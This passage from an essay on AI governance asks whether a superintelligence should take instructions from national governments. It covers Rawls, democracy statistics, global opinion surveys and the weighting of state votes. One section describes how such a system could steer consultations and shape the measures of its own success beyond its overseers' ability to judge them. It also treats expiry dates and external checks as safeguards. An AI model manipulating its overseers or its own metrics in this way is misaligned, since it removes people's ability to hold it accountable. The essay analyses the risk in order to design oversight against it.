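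### Rules negotiated between states

Defenders of states can also argue, as Miller does, that some legitimate rules need not come from a democratic vote. States can negotiate valuable international regulations that no electorate controls directly. Miller suspects that plans to democratise the United Nations look less attractive once one examines how they would work and what decisions they would produce. If Miller is right, a superintelligence might reasonably take instructions from governments on matters they already settle by treaty.

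A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, but a superintelligence that followed a majority of governments would also bind the ones that voted no. To keep the legitimacy that comes from agreement, it would have to act only on what every government accepted, which would give each of nearly two hundred governments a veto. That might be a sensible rule for something as drastic as altering the atmosphere, but it would be a poor one for stopping an engineered virus, since a single government could then expose everyone else to it. The argument from negotiation also assumes that governments represent their people, which many unelected ones may not.

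### Rawls's agreement among peoples

John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) is the fullest precedent for a worldwide agreement that treats peoples, rather than individuals, as the parties. In earlier work, Rawls had asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. *The Law of Peoples* repeats the exercise internationally, with representatives who each speak for a whole people without knowing its population, territory, wealth or military strength.

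Rawls thinks they would agree on eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Peoples should respect one another's independence and equality, keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, go to war only in self-defence and observe limits on how they fight. They should also honour human rights and help societies whose conditions prevent them from having just or decent institutions. None of the principles limits the inequality between rich and poor peoples.

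Rawls speaks of peoples rather than states because states have traditionally claimed the right to fight for their own interests and to treat their populations as they like. Peoples, as he defines them, claim neither right. Liberal democracies qualify, and so do some "decent" undemocratic societies that respect basic human rights, keep the peace and consult their members in some way. Aggressive or seriously abusive regimes take no part in the agreement. Rawls is therefore a precedent for using collective units, but not for including every existing state.

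Rawls also defends borders while admitting that history drew them arbitrarily. A government looks after a territory and its population over the long run, much as an owner looks after property, and land for which nobody in particular is responsible tends to deteriorate. This is a reason to have borders regardless of where they run. But the argument works best for land. No people owns the upper atmosphere, so the analogy gives no people a special claim to decide about it.

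The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge had used Rawls's own method to argue for an agreement among persons. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that nobody deserves to be born in a country with oil, just as nobody deserves their natural talents. Since trade and investment tie countries together, the representatives should choose principles for the whole world, without knowing which country anyone belongs to. They would then want global inequalities to benefit the worst-off people anywhere. Pogge made a similar argument in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), and later proposed a tax on the use of natural resources to help the world's poor. Both thought Rawls's approach gave individuals too little weight. A representative who knows only that their people is stable and decently governed has little reason to ask how its poorest members are doing.

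In his reply, Rawls imagines two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second, since each freely chose its course. He also worries that an agreement among free and equal individuals would build in liberal ideas from the start, leaving decent peoples who are not liberal with nothing to negotiate. Samuel Freeman, a philosopher who defends Rawls, adds that strict principles of distribution apply among people who share political institutions and a system of property, and that the world has no such common system.

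These replies are weaker when applied to a superintelligence. A system that enforced rules and allocated resources worldwide would be close to the common institution that Freeman says is missing. If it produced most of the world's wealth, the industrious country could no longer say that it was richer because it had saved. The point about toleration holds up better, because a people that disagrees with liberal ideas might well want its own representative, and would have good reason to object if the superintelligence reorganised its way of life after a worldwide vote.

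### Why each society's own principles are not enough

Gabriel starts from Rawls's idea that different societies can live by different principles. An AI could then follow the principles of justice of the society it operates in, provided that the society's members really supported them. People in the United States, for example, have criticised parole-recommendation algorithms for departing from American standards of fairness. Gabriel finds this approach appealing but gives three reasons why it can't be enough.

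One reason is that some societies have oppressive practices, and wide support within a society does not make such practices acceptable. Nor does controlling a territory give a government the right to decide how AI is used there. Another reason is that societies with decent principles still disagree, and sincere moral disagreement has often led groups into conflict. AI systems that each followed a different society's principles could continue those conflicts. The last reason is that advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide into national versions. Governments have changed how the internet works in their own countries, for instance, but its basic protocols still affect everyone.

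These are objections to giving each country its own rules for AI. They apply less to a proposal in which states jointly choose one set of rules, because that proposal is already based on the idea that some rules must be common. Only the worry about oppression applies just as strongly, since a government that mistreats its people would help write the rules for everyone else.

Gabriel looks for common principles in human rights, which people from many traditions endorse for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open. An AI would get more guidance from rights to goods such as health care, but fewer people agree on them. Gabriel also suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance might insist that AI benefit the worst-off people in the world. This view is closer to Beitz's use of Rawls than to *The Law of Peoples*.

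Involving states might make the search for common principles more regionally representative. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents in which companies had written the largest share and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. A body with a seat for every state would at least include those regions.

### Consulting billions of people directly

The practical case for states is that nobody else can reach so many people. Miller notes that even philosophers who favour an unbounded demos concede that it cannot exist in practice. But they were writing about human institutions, and a superintelligence might make an unbounded demos possible.

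Interviewing each of the world's nearly six billion adults for an hour would take about three million people a year, if each worked 2,000 hours. A superintelligence could hold a great many conversations at once, in each person's own language. It could explain a proposal, answer questions and return when the proposal changed. This would help address some of Song's worries about information and meet Theuns's demand that rulers explain themselves to every citizen.

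Direct consultation would weaken the practical argument for letting governments speak for their citizens, or for counting votes by state. A system that has already heard from each Kenyan and each Peruvian has no practical need to reduce their answers to one vote per country. Consultation would do much less to create solidarity, because a majority can know exactly what a minority wants and still not care.

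It would also create a problem of trust. The same system would ask the questions and act on the answers, and it might be very good at steering people towards the answers it preferred. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that people can hold an institution to account only if they can judge its performance independently. They can judge a central bank by inflation, and legislators with their own economists can question its officials. Rost thinks a superintelligence could understand the measures of its own success better than anyone overseeing it, and could influence those measures. Its explanations might be impossible to follow even if it disclosed everything.

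Somebody outside the system would therefore have to check that the people it consulted existed, that each had answered only once, and that it had recorded their answers correctly. National electoral offices could do part of this by holding an ordinary ballot on a sample of the questions and comparing the results. So even with direct consultation, states would still be useful for keeping registers and counting independently. A government could abuse either job to falsify the result, but it would be easier to catch if its figures disagreed with the system's.

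A register would be more necessary if AI systems gained the vote. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) points out that a digital mind could copy itself, and that its copies might all vote the same way. If a system listened to everyone who answered, human voters could become a small minority.

### Making today's borders permanent

People have usually been able to change bad borders eventually, though it has often taken a war. A superintelligence might make that much harder. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could bring a more stable social order or more reliable ways of making commitments, so early decisions could have predictable effects far into the future. They do not discuss borders, but one can extend the point to them. A system that kept the peace and continued to consult the states it started with could preserve those states long after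 people would otherwise have rearranged them.

In a simple model, a badly drawn constituency does the same amount of harm every year, and people have a probability *r* of correcting it each year, so it lasts 1/*r* years on average. If a more stable world reduced *r* from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, that average would rise from 50 years to 1,000, and the expected harm would be twenty times as great. A default that seemed tolerable for a generation or two may not be worth accepting if it is expected to last 1,000 years.

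The same calculation applies to every other starting point. A worldwide count of individuals could also become permanent, and so could a lasting majority's control of it. The model supports making the starting point easy to change. Starting with states makes this harder if each state has its own vote, because governments that gain from the present arrangement would be voting on whether to keep it.

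Stability also gives some reason to keep existing states at the beginning. Bostrom and colleagues want the transition to advanced AI to preserve enough continuity to maintain order and to avoid needlessly concentrating power or reshuffling people's positions. Starting with existing states would help with that, but this goal does not require keeping them for a thousand years.

### Limited scope and scheduled revision

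A defender of states can try to meet these objections by limiting what the superintelligence decides. Rost describes such an arrangement, though for a system that holds authority itself instead of deferring to a vote. The system's mandate would cover a specified area, such as monitoring risks to humanity's survival or checking compliance with treaties. National and local institutions would keep authority over everything else. Humans could suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and it would need regular reauthorisation.

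Limiting which questions are decided globally answers much of the objection from mismatched constituencies. If Kenya keeps control of its schools, Song's and Miller's reasons for bounded electorates still apply to decisions about them. The case for states is weak on global questions, but this matters less when fewer questions are global. Abizadeh could accept a similar division of labour, since each member has more control in a smaller unit.

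Some questions are neither national nor global, though. A dam on a river that runs through three countries concerns parts of all three and hardly anyone else. The states could negotiate over it, or the superintelligence could consult the people who live along the river. Consulting them may be fairer, but someone would have to decide who counts as living along the river, and creating a new electorate for every river would bring back the instability that worries Song. States already exist, so they can at least serve as a fallback when the parties cannot agree on anything better.

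Keeping the scope limited may also be hard. Rost expects constant pressure to widen it, because a system that is better than every human institution at nearly everything will always seem the efficient choice for the next task. The case for resisting that pressure has to rest on people's interest in governing themselves, even when they do it less well. Someone must also judge whether a question lies within the mandate, and if the superintelligence does so, it sets the limits of its own authority.

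The European Union has a procedure for disputes of this kind. If national parliaments holding at least a third of the allocated votes object within eight weeks that a draft law belongs at a lower level, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may still keep it. Twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a regulation on the right to take collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments didn't support it. To restrain a superintelligence, such an objection would need to halt the action until humans had settled the matter.

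Scheduled revision addresses permanence more directly, but its effect depends on who votes in the review. In the hypothetical world of Arden, Borland and Corvia, Arden has 100 million voters, Borland 30 million and Corvia 20 million. Suppose the states have used bloc voting for twenty years and must now decide whether to replace it with a worldwide count. Arden's voters want the change and the others do not. If the states vote as blocs, they keep bloc voting by two to one. If everyone votes individually, they abolish it by 100 million to 50 million. In both cases the voters choose the method used in the review, just as each electorate in the dispute over the dam voted in favor of itself.

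A better rule would be for the arrangement to expire unless majorities of both states and individuals renew it. Borland and Corvia could then no longer keep their advantage by doing nothing, and Arden could not impose a new system on them, so all three would have a reason to bargain. But if the superintelligence were guarding against engineered viruses, expiry would put everyone at risk, and whichever state feared the viruses least could hold out for the best terms.

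The most urgent protections could continue for a short time while the parties negotiated. Temporary powers do sometimes end. Rost recounts that in 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator for at most six months, and that he dealt with the military crisis and resigned within about sixteen days. But Rost also notes that emergency powers often outlast the emergency, and that Rome's limits worked because other Romans could enforce them. An expiry date for a superintelligence would similarly need people who could tell whether it had stopped, and who could stop it if it hadn't.

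## Whether a state's answer is its people's answer

An expiry date gives control of a superintelligence to whoever can renew its mandate. If states renew the mandate, people control the superintelligence only to the extent that their state conveys what they want.

### From the citizen to the AI

When governments are the principals, an instruction passes through several people before it reaches the superintelligence. A citizen of Corvia forms an opinion about a plan to cool the planet and votes in a national election. A party takes office, its cabinet settles on a position, and a delegate sends only that position to the superintelligence. Corvia's delegate votes yes, although 11 million of the country's 20 million voters oppose the plan.

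One possible explanation is that Corvia has no free elections. Its government may still agree with the public on many questions, and may even poll people privately because it fears unrest. But when it disagrees with them, they cannot replace it. Such governments often hold elections anyway. Steingrüber and Baum point out that an approach to AI alignment may be "democratic in name only" if its procedure turns people's input into rules poorly. Their extreme example is a bowling tournament. An election in which the opposition cannot appear on television has a similar defect, although it looks more respectable.

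Unfree elections also weaken the argument that large electorates make good decisions. Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the electorate grows. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But if all 1,001 believe the same state broadcaster, the majority is right only as often as the broadcaster is. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions in any country, but a government that controls the news makes the problem much worse.

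Corvia could also be a democracy whose voters chose between parties on tax policy. Suppose 12 million people vote for a low-tax party that favours the cooling plan, though only 5 million of them favour it themselves. The other party gets 8 million votes, 4 million of them from people who like the plan. The low-tax party wins with 60 per cent of the vote and, without breaking any promises, votes yes for Corvia, though only 45 per cent of voters favour the plan.

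The same thing can happen when voters care about every issue equally. In the following example, each voter picks the party they agree with on at least two of three issues.

| Share of voters | Taxes | Health | AI | Party they vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| 20% | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| 20% | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| 40% | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

A Red party can win an election by 60 to 40 even though 60 per cent of voters prefer the Blue party's position on each issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A separate vote on the AI question avoids it, which is an advantage of asking citizens directly rather than their government.

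On some questions, governments also have interests of their own. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about regulating AI, includes a question on whether the respondent's country should work with others to solve global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty. A citizen can weigh the benefits against the loss of national control, but a cabinet answering the question is deciding how much of its own power to give up.

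A fair referendum would still leave some people permanently outvoted. Suppose 4 million of Corvia's voters belong to a linguistic minority and disagree with the majority about most of what the superintelligence should do. Someone with an independent 40 per cent chance of losing each vote would lose ten in a row only about once in 10,000 times, so a group that has lost ten in a row is probably facing a majority that will keep outvoting it. Miller's reason for accepting defeat is that alliances shift and the losers will win another time, but this does not apply to such a group.

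If Corvia casts a single vote, its minority doesn't affect the answer the superintelligence receives, whereas a worldwide count would include the minority's 4 million votes. Corvia could also include them by reporting the number of votes on each side instead of only the winner. But once every state does that, anyone can add up the votes, and little reason remains to count by state except to give small states extra weight.

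### How many governments answer to their people

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, rates political systems with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) uses its data to sort 179 countries into four types. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, a vote for every adult, and enough freedom of speech and association for the opposition to compete. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the government. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of the standard for electoral democracy, and closed autocracies hold no meaningful multiparty elections.

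| Type of government at the end of 2025 | Countries | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 2.3 billion | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 3.8 billion | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 1.6 billion | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 0.6 billion | 7% |

Altogether, 74 per cent of people live in autocracies, though the exact number depends on some borderline cases. Nord and colleagues think that 13 of the democracies could be autocracies, and 8 of the autocracies could be democracies. India's classification matters most because of its size. Counting India as a democracy would lower the share of people living in autocracies to about 56 per cent. Also counting Indonesia as a democracy, which Nord and colleagues consider a borderline case, would still leave the share a little over half.

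These figures complicate treating governments as principals. If each of the 179 governments had one vote, autocracies would cast 92 of them, a narrow majority. If votes were proportional to population, they would cast about 74 per cent. Giving larger countries more votes is normally a way to treat people equally, but here it would mostly give more power to governments that those people cannot remove. Any scheme for weighting states therefore has to consider who casts the extra votes.

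The share of people living under autocracy does not measure how many disagree with their government. Some autocratic governments are popular, and even an unpopular one has much the same interests as its people on some questions. No government wants an engineered plague, so the superintelligence could learn something useful from an autocrat's vote on stopping one. It would learn much less from the same autocrat's vote on whether AI may help the police identify protesters, which is another reason to limit what governments may decide.

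A state's democratic status can also change. Our World in Data, using the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. The United States is still classed as a democracy, but in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, it was no longer classed as a liberal one. If designers had listed democratic principals in 2016 and never revised the list, governments on it would now speak for well over a billion people who have since lost the power to replace them.

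### Excluding autocracies or asking their citizens

A designer could respond by having the superintelligence take instructions only from democracies, but about 6 billion people would then have no say in a system that binds them. According to Nord and colleagues, everyone in Western Europe and North America lives in a democracy, but only 11 per cent of people in East Asia and the Pacific do, and about 2 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Central Asia. The United States' share of the represented population would rise from about 4 per cent to 16 per cent.

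If states without free elections were excluded, a Kazakh who has never had a free vote at home would also lose a vote on the atmosphere. The excluded governments would have little reason to cooperate, and their acceptance was a large part of the argument for starting with states. Someone would also have to rule on the borderline cases, knowing that each ruling could shift power over the superintelligence.

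Other organisations could perhaps speak for these people. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators with enough expertise could represent the public in technical decisions about AI. This would be hardest in the countries where people most need such representation. Nord and colleagues find that repression of civil society is getting worse in 30 of the 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Exiles can speak more freely, but the people at home did not choose them and may not agree with them.

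That leaves asking citizens directly. Many autocratic governments permit opinion polls, and the latest round of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, includes Egypt and Bangladesh. But a government has much more reason to block a question about whether a superintelligence should ignore its orders than one about whether AI is good for humanity. The superintelligence might be able to reach people's phones without the government's permission, but it would then be breaking the law of a state it is supposed to consult, and the people who replied might suffer for it.

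Even with permission, people may be afraid to answer honestly. Nord and colleagues report that over the past decade journalists and media outlets have censored themselves more in 39 countries, and that protection from torture has worsened substantially in 33. People under such governments have good reason to give a stranger the official answer.

Survey researchers have a partial solution called randomised response. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they oppose their government's policy on AI. Each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails tell the truth. The pollster therefore can't tell from a yes whether that person opposes the policy. If 620 people say yes, about 500 of them did so because the coin came up heads. The other 120 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 24 per cent oppose the policy.

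The coin makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so the pollster needs about five times as many people for the same precision. The method also fails if people do not believe the coin protects them. It can show a superintelligence roughly what a frightened population thinks, but it cannot replace an election, where people expect their actual votes to be counted.

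### Variation within and between countries

Even if every government faithfully reported what most of its people wanted, there might be no such thing as a Kenyan or Peruvian view of AI. Researchers study this by measuring how much of the variation in people's answers is between countries and how much is within them.

Suppose three people in Arden rate an AI policy 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and three people in Borland rate it 4, 6 and 8. The averages are 4 and 6, and the overall average is 5. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it divides exactly into two parts:

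total variance = variance between countries + average variance within countries

3.67 = 1.00 + 2.67

The difference between the countries accounts for 1.00 / 3.67, or 27 per cent, of the total variance, and disagreement among people in the same country accounts for the other 73 per cent. Guessing each person's rating from their country's average therefore gives a squared error 27 per cent smaller than always guessing 5.

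The share varies a lot with the question. *Les Misérables*, a study of low well-being around the world, applies a version of this method to more than 1.8 million survey responses. Differences between countries account for about 24 per cent of the variation in whether people rate their lives poorly, but only 9 per cent of the variation in whether they felt angry, stressed, sad and worried the day before.

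*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared people's values across countries using three sets of data: responses from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries to a questionnaire Schwartz had developed, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey data on 84,887 people in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity, which concerns obedience and self-restraint, looked like a good candidate for a value shared within a culture but not across cultures.

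This counts against the idea that each nation has its own values that only its own representative could express. But it doesn't show that humanity agrees about AI. Two people who both value autonomy can disagree about whether a superintelligence should stop them from taking a dangerous drug. Students and teachers are also a poor guide to the values of people who left school early, though the other two data sets were representative of their countries.

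Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend nations as units for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so researchers should look at averages instead of individuals. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, most of the remaining variation was between nations. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings explained very little beyond what nations did.

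These results are more compatible than they look. If *B* is the variance between countries and *W* is the variance within them, countries account for *B* / (*B* + *W*) of the variation among individuals. In averages of *n* randomly chosen compatriots, individual differences mostly cancel out, and countries' share rises to *B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*). With the numbers for Arden and Borland, averaging groups of 50 raises it from 27 to 95 per cent without any change in individual opinions. Some of what cancels out is error, such as misread questions, which makes compatriots look more divided than they are. But a lot of it is real disagreement of the kind a vote is supposed to settle.

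Akaliyski and colleagues therefore give defenders of states a good reply to those who would group people by religion or language instead, since those groups would not be much more united. Their work does not give a reason to count groups rather than individuals.

National averages may also be moving apart. *Worldwide divergence of values* tracks answers to 40 questions in 76 countries that took part in several waves of the World Values Survey, and concludes that values have diverged, as measured by the spread of the countries' averages. It rightly measures disagreement within each country separately, because two countries' averages can move apart while both countries remain deeply divided.

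A constituency does not need to be unanimous, and when countries have similar mixtures of opinion, counting by state often gives the same result as counting individuals. Suppose all countries are the same size, and the share of people who favour a proposal averages 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points between countries. If the shares follow a bell curve, about 98 per cent of countries vote yes. If the average is only 52 per cent, about a third vote no. In both cases, differences between countries account for only about 1 per cent of the total variance in opinion. A close question can therefore split the world's states into opposing camps even when knowing a person's nationality is of almost no help in predicting their opinion.

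### National attitudes to AI

The broadest recent evidence is in *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which uses provisional data from the latest round of the World Values Survey. The survey asked 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose one or the other, a weighted 57 per cent said good.

To see whether broader values explained the split, Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven profiles based on their social position and their answers to questions that weren't about AI. For example, one profile contained secular people with liberal views on private life, and another contained religious people with traditional views on the family. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49 to 62 per cent across the profiles. But differences between profiles accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation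 in individual answers, so knowing someone's general outlook barely helps to predict what they think of AI.

They also sorted the countries into three groups based on similar values. The last column below is a rough calculation, from the other two, of the share who think AI is good when the total includes people who had not heard of it.

| Countries | Think AI is good, among those with a view | Had a view, instead of not having heard of AI | Think AI is good, among both |
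|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | 82.5% | About 54% |
| Ten others, including Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru | 57.3% | 87.0% | About 50% |
| Ten others, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States | 61.0% | 94.2% | About 57% |

Among people with a view on AI, the group that includes Egypt is the most favourable, but the group that includes Canada is the most favourable when people who had never heard of AI are also counted. A government reporting its people's opinion of AI would have to decide how to count citizens who had none, and could choose the method that suited it. By either count, each group contains a large minority who disagree. Even in the most favourable group, a third of those with a view thought AI was bad for humanity.

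Countries differ in what goes along with a favourable view of AI. The best predictor overall was believing that science and technology make the world better. In the group of countries that includes Canada and Japan, a one-standard-deviation increase in that belief went with a 14-point higher chance of thinking AI is good. The increase was 8 points in the group that includes Kenya and Peru, and there was no clear relationship in the group that includes Egypt and Indonesia.

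Flanders and Nungsari also trained a statistical model on 23 of the countries and used it to predict answers in the one left out. They scored it by how often it ranked a random person who thought AI was good above a random person who thought it was bad, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.65, compared with 0.73 for models trained on the country itself. For Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the score was below 0.55. A superintelligence could therefore easily misjudge what Egyptians want if it relied on what Canadians and Kenyans say. This is a fairly good argument for asking people in each country separately, but it does not show that each country should have a single vote.

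The 24 samples do not include China, India, Russia or Brazil. China and India alone have about a third of the world's people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of 251 earlier publications, finds that most studies covered Western and Northern countries, and that hardly any asked about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do). So even in well-surveyed countries, the surveys mostly show what people think of present-day AI, and those opinions may be a poor guide to what they would want from a superintelligence.

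Smaller studies can make countries look more different than they are. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compares which ethical principles 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia want AI systems to follow. Two-thirds of the Chinese participants were under 35, compared with 30 per cent of the Americans. Only 17 of the 228 Germans were 50 or older. Unless researchers correct for age, any difference between the Chinese and American answers could be partly due to the Chinese participants being younger.

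### What people want AI systems to do

Researchers have also asked people how AI systems should behave. The best-known early attempt was the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Its 2018 report covered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and sorted the countries into three broad clusters. But the players were volunteers with internet access, disproportionately young men. GlobalOpinionQA, published by Anthropic researchers in 2023, compared a language model's answers to survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. PRISM, from 2024, recorded which chatbot responses 1,500 people preferred, which lets researchers study individuals as well as nations.

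For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four responses to each. For most requests, the four included two model-generated responses that the researchers had picked to contrast traditional values with secular ones, or an emphasis on security with one on self-expression. If someone mentions a bereavement, for example, a chatbot could offer comfort from their faith or say that healing takes time.

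Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices to place them on both scales. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers were in every corner. Some Indians had much more in common with some French people than with their neighbours. A chatbot designed for the average Indian would therefore suit many Indians badly.

The spread probably overstates how much people's settled values differ. Each person saw, on average, only about seven requests for each of the two scales, so their averages would vary quite a bit even if everyone had the same tastes and picked at random. Still, the result fits what Fischer and Schwartz found with other methods.

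The same researchers then tested 21 language models on the same requests. When the models wrote in English, nearly all of their responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. This also affects research on what people want, because the options people choose between usually come from such models. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four ordinary responses from a model included none with traditional values, or none that stressed security, so people who would have preferred one could not choose it. When the researchers asked a model for four responses that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional option rose from 15 to 60 per cent.

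Whoever writes the options in a vote on a superintelligence would have the same influence. A government could offer its citizens a choice between two policies it already likes, then truthfully report that most citizens preferred one. The superintelligence could do this too, perhaps without anyone intending it.

Zhang and colleagues used the more varied options to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1 per cent in PRISM. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can directly measure how much they disagree. But the participants were paid workers on a data-labelling platform, and the smaller set balanced for age, gender and ethnicity has only 2,215 people. The five countries do not include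 China or any African country.

Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys about AI run by the Collective Intelligence Project, reaches many more countries. Each of its first seven waves had about 1,000 participants from 50 to 70 countries. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely these samples resembled the world's population. If *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* is its share of the population, the index is

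1 − ½ × (the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all groups).

A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a pollster interviewed equal numbers of people in Arden, Borland and Corvia, which have 67, 20 and 13 per cent of their world's voters. The score would be about two-thirds, so the pollster would have to move about a third of the interviews to another country to match the population. Hadfield and Konya note that treating each person equally is a choice, and that other purposes may justify other targets.

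Global Dialogues scored 0.60 on average for countries alone, and 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. No sample of 1,000 could score much above 0.79 on these combinations, because there are more than 2,600 of them. The World Values Survey scored lower, at about 0.20, because it covered fewer countries, although its waves averaged some 57,600 people.

Researchers can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the estimates less precise. Suppose 45 per cent of a population is rural but only 5 per cent of the sample is. Each rural answer must then count nine times as much as it would unweighted, so a few unusual rural respondents can distort the result. With 1,000 respondents, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 230 people chosen at random. Rural people were badly underrepresented in Global Dialogues. After weighting by country and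 by urban or rural residence, a typical wave was only as precise as a random sample of fewer than 100 people. Weighting also cannot correct for groups with nobody in the sample.

Hadfield and Konya point out that no complete list of the world's population exists to sample from. National registers and censuses come closest, and if states compile them honestly, they could help a superintelligence find the villagers whom a survey of online volunteers would miss.

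## How to weight states of very different size

A superintelligence can learn from an honest register how many people a state has, but not how much the state's vote should count if each state votes as a unit. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, puts India's population at about 1.48 billion. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people. India has roughly 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, yet each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly.

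The Assembly has 193 members, so 97 make a majority. According to UN population estimates, the 97 smallest members have about 280 million people. That is 3.4 per cent of humanity, and fewer people than live in the United States. If each of these states followed a bare majority of its own citizens, 1.7 per cent of the world could outvote the rest. The rule allows this exact result, but it is unlikely because the 97 include Norway, Libya, Paraguay and Singapore, which have little reason to vote together.

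### How the losing side can win

In two-tier voting, people vote inside each constituency, and the constituencies then vote among themselves. Suppose state A has 100 voters, who all want option Y. States B and C have 30 voters each, and each state splits 16 to 14 in favour of option X. With one vote per state, X wins two to one, although only 32 of the 160 voters, or 20 per cent, want it.

Bloc voting adds to the problem of unequal size. If votes are proportional to population, A has 100 votes out of 160 and Y wins. But suppose A instead splits 51 to 49 for X, while everyone in B and C wants Y. All 100 of A's votes go to X, which wins with the support of only 51 voters out of 160, or 32 per cent. A state that votes as a bloc counts a narrow majority as if it were unanimous, and the larger the state, the more people this can misrepresent.

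Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, give an example with seven states and 100 million people. One state has 49 million people, three have 16 million each and three have 1 million each. The supporters of a proposal are 25 million people in the largest state, a quarter of the people in each middle-sized state and two-thirds of the people in each small one. Although 61 million people oppose the proposal, it wins four of the seven states, and 52 of 100 votes if weights are proportional to population. If each state's weight is the square root of its population in millions, the weights are 7, 4 and 1, and the proposal fails by 12 to 10.

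This example makes square-root weights look better than they are. In the same union, suppose that everyone in the largest state and two of the three small states wants a proposal, everyone in the third small state opposes it, and each middle-sized state opposes it by 9 million to 7 million. In total, 72 million people want the proposal. Proportional weights pass it by 51 to 49, but square-root weights reject it by 13 to 9.

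No set of weights can guarantee that the council agrees with the public, as Kirsch and Langner point out in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2018). In the 2000 American presidential election, Al Gore won more votes than George W. Bush but lost in the Electoral College. A designer can only look for weights that do well on average, and must first decide what doing well means.

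### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, took up the problem in 1946 with the UN General Assembly in mind. He wanted every citizen to have the same voting power, which is the probability that their vote decides the outcome. In a two-tier vote, a citizen decides the outcome only if their vote decides how their state votes and their state's vote decides the result in the council.

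The first of these probabilities depends on the size of the state. The calculation goes like this:

1. A state has *n* voters, where *n* is an odd number equal to 2*j* + 1. One voter decides the result only if the other 2*j* split evenly.
2. If each of the others votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, independently of everyone else, there are 2²ʲ equally likely patterns of votes. In (2*j*)! / (*j*!)² of them, the two sides are equal.
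3. The probability of an even split is therefore (2*j*)! / (2²ʲ × (*j*!)²).
4. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation for factorials reduces this to 1 / √(π*j*), or about √(2 / (π*n*)).

A voter's probability of deciding the result is exactly one half with three voters, about 8 per cent with 101, about 1 in 1,250 with a million, and about 1 in 2,500 with four million. A state of four million voters therefore has four times as many voters as a state of one million, but each is half as likely to decide the state's result. To give everyone the same overall influence, the larger state should be twice as likely as the smaller one to decide the vote in the council. Penrose's rule is that a state's power in the council should rise with the square root of its population.

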